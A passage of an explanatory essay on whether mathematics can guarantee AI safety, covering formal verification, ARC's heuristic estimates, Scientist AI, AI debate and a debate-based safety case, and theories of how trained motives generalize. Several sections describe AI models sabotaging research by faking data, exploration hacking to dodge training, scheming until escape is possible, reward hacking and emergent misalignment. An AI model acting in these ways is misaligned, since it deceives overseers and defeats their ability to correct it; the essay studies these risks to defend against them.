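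Supporters of proof acknowledge that few engineers use formal methods today, but they expect this to change as AIs become better at mathematics and attackers become more dangerous. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports verified software, but warns that it cannot replace work on the safety of general AI. It argues that developers who offered only systems they could verify would lose to competitors with more capable ones. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most of the work comes at the start, and that once good specifications and tools exist, checking each new system should take little effort.

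### What happened to Britain's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded, set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. If the programme succeeded, governments might agree that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a larger version of the pump's gate.

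The plan has since changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. The money went to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. Dalrymple explained that ordinary commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have most of the abilities the programme needed. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, wrote in May 2026 that an international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

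The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects that share £22 million, including ones on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and independent attackers test what they build. ARIA accepts further proposals on a rolling basis and reviews them quarterly. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

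ARIA said it gave up its first plan because of the speed of AI progress and the politics, not because anyone had shown that guarantees about the physical world were impossible. But the new plan does start where world models and specifications are easiest to write. Verified software could help the company directly, since its AI will run on computers and may try to get out of them. Ammann also lists an open question that the company shares. AIs can speed up formal methods without anyone trusting them blindly, but how much they help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

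### Estimates in place of proofs

A weaker aim is to estimate how often a network will do something harmful by looking at how it works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, studies *heuristic arguments*, which are like proofs except that new information can overturn them. They rest on a *presumption of independence*, which means that the estimator treats two quantities as unrelated unless someone has given a reason to think they are related. Mark Xu discusses a paper he co-wrote on this presumption in an episode of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety.

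Suppose one unit in a network adds up 100 signals, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the network does something harmful if the total is 50 or more. The total reaches 50 only if at least 75 signals are +1. If the signals are independent, the probability of this is the same as that of getting at least 75 heads in 100 fair coin tosses, about 2.8 in ten million. A tester would have to run the network about 3.5 million times to expect to see the harmful behavior once.

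Now someone studies the weights and notices that the signals come in 50 identical pairs. The total reaches 50 only if at least 38 of the 50 pairs are +1, and the probability of that is about 1.5 in 10,000. This estimate is more than 500 times the first, although nobody has run the network. Another connection found later may change the estimate again. A proved upper bound cannot change in this way, but it may be impossible to find for a large network.

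In an overview of its research, ARC says it wants to treat how often a model will cause a catastrophe as an estimation problem of this kind. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, without waiting for a catastrophe to appear in a test. They could also use this approach to notice when a model gives a good-looking answer for an unusual reason.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, an ARC researcher reports that methods that use a network's internals estimate the probabilities of rare events better than simple sampling does. The team has since moved to theory about simpler networks with random weights. It conjectures that whenever a quantity can be estimated by running a network on random inputs, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the current goal as methods that are certifiably at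 least as accurate as sampling. Random networks have learned nothing, so even if this work succeeded completely, the results would still have to be extended to trained models.

The theory also has gaps. ARC researchers tried to define precisely what makes a heuristic estimate good. *Research update* reports that their proposed standard of accuracy ran into obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments, and that they rejected it without finding a replacement. A discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a problem closer to the company's fear. A method that explains a model's good performance might leave out scheming, because scheming contributes nothing to that performance. The method would have to explain the scheming without also explaining countless other irrelevant details. A commenter who had returned to ARC wrote that the centre had much clearer answers to most such questions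 in 2026 than in 2025, but wasn't sure that sceptics would find them more comforting. ARC's executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

Even a perfect method would need a mathematical definition of catastrophe and a description of the inputs, both from outside the network. The definition brings back the difficulty of specifying harm. The method needs the description because its estimate applies only to a given distribution of inputs. In the example, the signals were equally likely to be +1 or −1. If inputs in month five of the company's programme make +1 more likely, the true risk will be higher than the estimate.

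### Bounds from an AI that only predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants an AI to build the world model. His *Scientist AI* would try to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. When another AI proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a gate would block the action if that probability was too high.

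An ordinary neural network is a poor choice for this job because it is often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Bengio's system would keep many theories in play, each with a probability that depends on how well it explains the data. Suppose it considers three theories about a new drug. One has a probability of 90 per cent and predicts a 0.1 per cent risk of serious harm. Another has 9 per cent and predicts a 1 per cent risk. The last has 1 per cent and predicts a 50 per cent risk. The average is:

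0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0068

The estimated risk is about 0.7 per cent, and most of it comes from the least likely theory. A system that used only the most likely theory would have reported 0.1 per cent.

A more cautious gate could use the highest risk predicted by any theory that has a probability of at least 1 per cent. If the true theory is one of these, it can be proved that the real risk is no higher than this figure, even if nobody knows which theory is true. However, the gate would treat the drug as having a 50 per cent risk, and would block many harmless actions for similar reasons.

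The bound fails if the true theory is missing or has too low a probability. Averaging over several models of the bomb would not have helped the designers of Castle Bravo if lithium-7 was inert in all of them. The probabilities also usually can't be computed exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues say that neural networks can approximate them, and expect the approximation to get closer to the right answer as the networks grow or train for longer. But the company has to decide after limited training, when some unknown error remains.

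They suggest reducing that risk by favouring theories that the system can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, so that people can read the theories and object to them. This may be enough for a theory about one drug, but experts could need longer to evaluate a theory about what a year of AI research will do to the world than the research itself would take.

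## Can debate between AIs guarantee correct answers that people cannot check?

People who cannot evaluate a piece of AI research on their own might be able to if a second AI pointed out the mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game. Two AI systems see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

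The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both sides, and developers can train systems on questions that no person could answer. A debate could help Wentworth's medieval lord only if it reduced the two AIs' disagreement about the black powder to something he could check.

### From a long dispute to one checkable step

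To find out how much a debate can settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. If this judge sees a single answer with its evidence, it can settle the problems in *NP*, which are those where every correct "yes" has evidence the judge can check. For example, a map coloured with three colours, with no two neighbours alike, is evidence that three colours are enough for that map.

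*PSPACE* contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. One such problem is whether the first player can always win a board game of limited length. Evidence that the first player can would have to include a reply to everything the opponent might do, which is far too much to read. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

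The difference between the two appears in what the judge, H, has to decide about a question q:

- Single answer: there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts.
- Debate: there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃, and so on, such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) accepts.

The first debater, usually called Alice, chooses x₁ and x₃, and her opponent Bob chooses x₂. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in the second form, with a number of turns that grows as a fixed power of the question's length. So a debate of that length gives the right answer if both sides play perfectly.

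Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 16. There are six, but Alice says seven. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes:

- Alice says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes 8 to 15.
- Alice says there is one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes 12 to 15.
- Alice says there is one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes 14 to 15.
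- Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. She could have put the false count somewhere else, but the two halves must add up to the number she has just defended, so at least one of them is always wrong. If she had said six, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. For the roughly 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes only 100 rounds, and the judge does some additions and checks one number.

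The debaters, however, have to count the primes in enormous ranges. The theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues say their complexity results are only analogies.

### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant, so the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. But in 2020 they described a problem they could not fix. Dishonest debaters could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

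Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Fast tests prove that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater says it has none, and argues that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one is false could use that ability to factor the number. Splitting the range again does not help. Bob won the debate about primes below 16 because he could count the primes in each half, but here he would know only that the whole claim was wrong.

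Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side's proof looks so different from the dishonest argument. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for it, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000, so the argument almost certainly contains a false step, but the debater does not know which one.

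An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. Either may be long and fail if any step is wrong, and in either case the other side may insist that there is an error somewhere. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random will miss it 99 per cent of the time.

This problem undermines most of what the PSPACE theorem seemed to offer. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is like NP except that the judge may also use randomness. They add that experts are often rightly confident of things they could never explain step by step to a layperson, because their confidence comes from having seen many cases. Much of the company's conceptual research would rest on this kind of confidence.

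*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate in which the honest side has a higher expected score even when its computing time is limited. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to documenting how and why every piece of a large program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

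### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative, prover-estimator debate, in which nobody has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the last level, a person judges the claim directly.

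Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In the older game, Bob has to guess, and he is right one time in ten. Over three levels of splitting he finds the error one time in 1,000. In the new game he gives every subclaim a probability of 90 per cent. If Alice says that this is too low for the subclaim she picks, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is:

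0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice therefore gains nothing from an error she cannot locate. (At levels where nobody knows the truth, the rules compare Bob's probability with the one implied by his probabilities at the next level.) The proof also lets Bob consult Alice's model in his calculations, so he can use whatever it can detect about where the error is.

The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of rounds after the opening claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice always answers correctly, can answer all her subclaims and has an argument with a known ρ, then:

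average reward ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can make sure that:

average reward ≤ (share of her answers that are right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Bob can make η as small as he likes by computing for longer. An Alice who is right 90 per cent of the time therefore gets at most about nine-tenths of the reward of one who is always right, so training that increases her reward should also make her more accurate. Bob's work multiplies by at least eight for each extra subclaim per round, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

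### Arguments that fail if one step fails

An argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of studies. If there are 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and the majority disappears if ten of those are wrong. In the worst case, ten of the 40 are always wrong, but which ten is random. Each favourable study then has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, and the majority has a 100 per cent chance of disappearing. This is four times as high, so ρ is 4.

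A proof that needs all of its 100 steps is much less stable. If exactly one randomly chosen step is wrong each time, each step has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 100. With three rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of 1/256 when ρ is 4, but only 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100, which is so small that she could hardly learn from it in training.

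Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. But a true claim also loses if Alice cannot find a stable argument for it, which makes the method less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on the exact results of many rough judgements. They suggest debaters could give mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and use debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence.

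The company's most important claim, "The successor will stay under human control," is probably unstable. It is false if any one of many things goes wrong, so an argument for it will tend to resemble the 100-step proof more than the drug studies. The debate might then reject the claim even if both AIs knew it was true.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the error, and the July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

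### A safety case with four claims

A correct theorem about a debate game does not by itself show that an AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, works out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The setting in the sketch resembles the company's. An AI agent does research for an AI developer in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a paper, and the developer resets the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

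The sketch rests on four claims, each of which needs a different mixture of mathematics and observation:

| Claim | What mathematics can supply | What people must observe or judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that good players with realistic computing needs exist | Whether training found them, and whether the agent held anything back |
| Good play means mostly correct answers | A proof that the debate gives nearly the same result as following up every argument and counterargument | Whether that exhaustive process would reach the truth, and whether the judges are good enough |
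| The error rate stays low in use | A limit on the total harm if training continues with an accurate reward | Whether the continued training works as planned and happens often enough |
| The use can tolerate the remaining errors | The probability of a given number of bad actions in one run | How many bad actions sabotage would take, and whether separate runs can coordinate |

Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can make this argument strongly with current techniques. Their diagram has an empty space where evidence that the relevant arguments are stable would go.

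They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over a long training run, but Alice can learn to exploit mistakes that judges share, as Wentworth warned about human ratings. She could also use a word in different senses, so that "failure" might mean a crash in one subclaim and any disappointing result in another. A judge who sees only the last subclaim will not notice, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against this.

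### How well people and models judge debates

Experiments can test whether judges tend to side with the truth. In the first one, in *AI safety via debate*, the debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only six of its pixels. With random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and to 74.4 per cent if the liar could adapt the lie during the game. Neither debater could lie about the pixels themselves.

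In a later experiment, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without a debate. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text, which suggests that part of the gain came from debaters finding the relevant passages. The company's judges would have access to all the research but would have difficulty understanding it.

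Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate, and human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the evidence.

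Elasky and colleagues made a fairer comparison by letting models defend their own answers. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. For three of five pairs of models, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. For the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

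They also found that removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect on the judge's score. A single critique provided most of the benefit. The PSPACE theorem gets its power from long exchanges, so these experiments support the use of AI critics much more than they support the theorem's picture of debate. (Rebuttals might still matter in training, which they did not study.)

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technical topics. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the true one of two statements 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent beforehand. They did not improve with a consultant.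 Debate helped people to overcome false beliefs, but 57.6 per cent is only a little better than chance. Groups of judges using weighted voting were right 65.3 per cent of the time.

Model judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of models did not do significantly better. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones, though the reverse was true in panels of different models. Since people cannot judge millions of training debates, developers would have to rely mostly on models that imitate human judges, and these results are a reason to be cautious about doing so.

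The results also depend on how much stronger the debaters are than their overseer. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A chess player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points in eleven games. At that gap, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time. Elasky and colleagues note that debate did best of the four games in the study, but success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

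The safety case requires training models through debate, but few experiments have done this. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, which was the first to find that such training reduces reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) compared with ordinary feedback from an AI. They also cite Wells and colleagues, who found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

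### Does training find honest play?

Even with perfect judges, the theorem describes only an *equilibrium*. In prover-estimator debate, this means that Alice has chosen the strategy that earns her the most when Bob gives his best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's strategy by starting with arbitrary probabilities and correcting them whenever Alice's model could distinguish them from the truth, and they show that a limited number of corrections is enough. Nobody could carry this out, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob of manageable size exists, but training would have to find him another way.

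Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that debate between AIs would guarantee correct answers that people cannot check. Computers can quickly find the equilibrium of a game small enough for every strategy to fit in a table, but debate between language models is a game far too large for that.

A capable model might also prevent training from reaching the equilibrium. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reward them. Suppose the company trains one model to play both sides, as in the sketch. If the model never mentions a certain kind of flaw when it plays Bob, it never loses by including that flaw when it plays Alice. Its scores would level off, and training would appear to have succeeded.

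One way to check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward then drops sharply, Bob had been missing arguments that would have beaten Alice. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that neither side was holding back, but the result would be the same if Bob kept avoiding those arguments. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable test and expect that one would require examining the model's internals. They still think this problem is easier than detecting scheming, because whether a model gave up reward it could have had is a better-defined question.

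This makes the quality of the judges even more important. If they have a blind spot, a model that explores every strategy is more likely to find it.

### The average answer and the fatal one

If all the theorem's conditions hold, more than 1 − 5ε of Alice's answers are correct at equilibrium, where ε measures how far the conditions are from holding perfectly. With ε at 0.1 per cent, up to one answer in 200 could be wrong, and the wrong answers could be the ones that matter most. The theorem also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as those in training. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues would keep running debates on the agent's answers and actions while it is in use, and retrain it at regular intervals.

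A low error rate is enough only if sabotage takes many errors. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1 per cent of them are bad, and it needs ten bad actions to sabotage the research. The agent then averages one bad action per run. If bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, which gives the same average. Without independence, the error rate guarantees only that sabotage succeeds in at most one run in ten.

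Continued training could lower this figure if debate caught some bad actions before the run ended. Resetting the data centre also makes it harder for the agent to spread a plan over several runs, although copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. The company could organise much of its programme as a series of short, isolated projects.

Debate cannot guarantee a correct decision about whether to train and deploy a successor, where a single wrong answer might be enough for a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such cases, because errors are no longer tolerable and retraining comes too late. They suggest having the agent propose many possible actions and debating them before it takes any. They think this could reduce the error rate, but not by enough to make up for the higher stakes. The company would also need evidence that a model that is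 honest in ordinary debates would stay honest when one lie could let it achieve all its goals.

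## Can theory predict how a trained system's motives carry over to new situations?

A model that was honest in every training debate has learned something that makes it honest in similar debates. Its behavior in a different situation depends on exactly what it learned, and its training record may be consistent with more than one explanation.

Suppose the company rewards its AI for reporting failed experiments, and a checker could have discovered every failure that occurred in training. Two rules would have earned exactly the same reward:

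- Report every failed experiment.
- Report every failed experiment that somebody could discover.

In month five, an experiment fails for a reason that no reviewer would notice. An AI that follows the first rule reports the failure, while one that follows the second keeps quiet. More training data of the same kind could not show which rule the AI follows, because both rules lead to the same behavior on all of it. Researchers usually use an AI's "motives" or "goals" to mean whatever determines what it does in a case like this.

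### What the training data leave open

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to explain the general problem. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. There are four possibilities for the other two, since each may be tasty or not. Whatever method she uses to predict them, she will get both right in one of the four possibilities, one right in two of them, and none right in the last. Averaged over the four possibilities, she is right half the time, no better than tossing a coin. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, extend this result to any learning method.

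The average gives all four possibilities equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since six bad bowls are then no evidence about the seventh. They accept the weaker conclusion that any procedure that makes predictions from data alone needs an *inductive bias*, a preference for some of the rules that fit the data over others. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), how well a method does on new cases depends on how well its bias matches the world.

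Many standard methods let people choose the bias openly and defend it for the problem at hand, much as Norton recommends for inductive inferences in general. Nobody writes down a neural network's bias, which results from the network's design and how developers adjust its numbers, so researchers have to discover it. Any prediction about the company's AI in month five therefore needs a bridging premise about which rules training favours.

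Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a case in which training favoured the wrong motive. In the video game CoinRun, an AI player has to jump over walls and gaps, avoid enemies and collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the player collected it about 95 per cent of the time. But it had learned to go right, so when researchers moved the coin, the player ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still jumping and dodging skilfully.

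Plaut thinks nobody can train an AI for every situation, and would rather have it notice when it is unsure and ask a person. In CoinRun, this approach worked moderately well at best. The player did fairly well if it asked for help whenever it gave no action a high probability, but some established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. The company's AI might likewise fail to notice that month five was different.

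### A preference for simple rules

The best-known candidate for the missing premise is that training favours simple rules. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that a learner with this preference can do well on every problem structured enough to have a short description. One way to express the preference is to give each rule a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its description in bits. If the first reporting rule takes 20 bits and the second takes 25, the first is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely.

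That would be good news for the company, since "report every failure" looks simpler than the same rule with an exception. But "go right" also looks simpler than "find the coin". *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple. This helps with recognising images or predicting the weather to the extent that the true patterns are simple. However, the simplest rule that earns the reward may not be the one the developer intended.

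It is also unclear what "simple" means for a network. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the length of a program that would do the same thing as the network from the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the network uses to do it. A rule could be short as a program but need many of a network's parameters.

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the length of a description with a property of the network. Many different settings of a network's numbers can fit the data equally well. The theory measures the volume of settings near a solution whose average error is within a small amount ε of the solution's error. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the *learning coefficient*. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, leaving more settings around the solution that fit almost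 as well.

If a network has a single adjustable number w and its error is w², the error is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This range has width 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. When ε is one in a million, the widths are 0.002 and about 0.063, so the second range is about 30 times as wide.

An ideal learner that considered every setting of the network's numbers would favour the solution with the lowest value of:

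n × (average error) + λ × ln n

Here n is the number of training examples. Suppose one solution has a λ of 10, and another has a λ of 30 but an average error 0.001 lower. The learner selects the first until 0.001n exceeds 20 ln n, at about 250,000 examples, and then switches to the second. The theory predicts that more data can suddenly change what a system has learned, even if the new data are of the same kind as the old.

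The company's two reporting rules have the same error on the training data, so only λ would separate them. If their λs differed by 1, the ideal learner would favour the rule with the lower λ by about n to 1. But real training adjusts one network step by step instead of considering every setting, so it may not reach that rule. To estimate each rule's λ, researchers would also need a network that follows it, and if the company could tell which of its networks followed which rule, it would already have solved much of its problem.

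### Counting the ways to become a schemer

Some researchers try to predict the outcome of training, without knowing its bias, by counting the goals that would produce good behaviour. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible over all future time. If it understands that it is in training, and that behaving well now will bring it power later, it has a reason to behave well. The same reason applies to an AI that wants staples. A huge variety of long-term goals would therefore produce excellent behaviour in training, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs a goal close to what its developers reward.

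According to what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because, among the possible models that do well in training, schemers outnumber non-schemers. He gives this argument less weight than a "hazy" version, because training might favour one whole class of goals over another. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide to where he ate. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so people should take the possibility seriously unless they have some reason to think that training avoids them.

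In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks are useless. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of rules that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these rules give nonsense answers to the remaining problems, yet the trained network did well on new ones.

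Networks can also reach such bad solutions. Researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on everything else, and found many that did no better than chance on new cases. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5 per cent of new cases right. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting fails because it treats every possibility as equally likely, and they think the hazy version has the same flaw.

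The addition example is a very good objection to the strict argument, because it shows that training can favour one kind of solution strongly enough to outweigh enormous numbers of alternatives. But it does not show whether training favours honest systems over schemers. An ordinary test exposes a network that has merely memorised its examples, because the network does badly on new problems of the same kind, but a schemer would do well on them. Similarly, the CoinRun player had learned the wrong thing, and what it learned still carried over to new levels.

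Belrose and Pope briefly argue that the preference works against scheming because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. A schemer, however, has to change its behaviour dramatically when it detects a subtle sign that it could now succeed. This kind of argument is more useful than counting because researchers can measure the preference it relies on. But many models already represent the difference between tests and real use internally, so the sign may not be subtle to them.

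Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods on long, varied tasks. He reached this figure by judgement rather than calculation. He thinks the chance is higher for more powerful models, and that developers might lower it by training on shorter tasks.

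One of Carlsmith's reasons for not giving a higher estimate is that scheming takes extra thought. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking for chances to escape. This may make it slightly worse at its tasks. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of having a simpler goal, which he considers tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the model, and a schemer still needs the concept of honesty to fake it.

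Scheming may also fail to protect the schemer's goals. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. By the end he might care about bricks and prefer quite different charities. Training keeps adjusting a schemer in the same way. An AI that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme, unless it expected later AIs to share its values or to reward it for helping them.

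### Motives learned from human text

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn rewards, and that lead to disaster once the system is powerful enough. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith doubts that the drives will be so strange. Language models learn from human writing first, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start rewarding particular behaviour. Evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a comparison, could not have made early humans care about "genetic fitness" as such, because humans had no such concept until recently.

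Carlsmith thinks an AI system that knows what honesty means is more likely to care about it, though it could know without caring. He adds that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. When current models misbehave, they mostly pursue goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding a shutdown. He complains that pessimists count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy.

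Human-like motives can also be bad ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. The model wrote the same kind of code in both cases, so the effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about the writer's intentions. If the company accidentally rewards its AI for hiding a few failures, the AI may learn something much broader than hiding failures.

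In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a way to teach a model the narrow task equally well but leave it better behaved in general. They found no strong example. This fits Belrose and Pope's claim that training is strongly biased toward some solutions, though here the bias was toward a badly behaved model.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before the narrow training, and found that this activity predicted how well aligned its answers to the different questions would be afterwards. The company would like to make this kind of prediction about its programme. The researchers could check their predictions by asking the trained model the questions, but the company cannot run the equivalent check, because it cannot safely give its AI a real chance to take over.

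Carlsmith finds it plausible that current models have quite alien motives, and that this will show as they become more powerful. He is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because he thinks people can settle for an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power. Such an AI doesn't need exactly human values, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use despite making mistakes no person would. But he accepts that alien motives would make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people.

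### Reasoning about any capable agent

Researchers in *agent foundations* try to avoid questions about training by asking what must be true of anything that pursues goals well. Suppose an AI prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, and will spend an hour of computing time to exchange a plan for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will exchange A for C, C for B, and then B for A, spending three hours to end up with the plan it started with. To avoid all such waste, an AI has to rank its options consistently. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if it also meets a few conditions on how it treats risk, it must act as if it were maximising the average value of some quantity.

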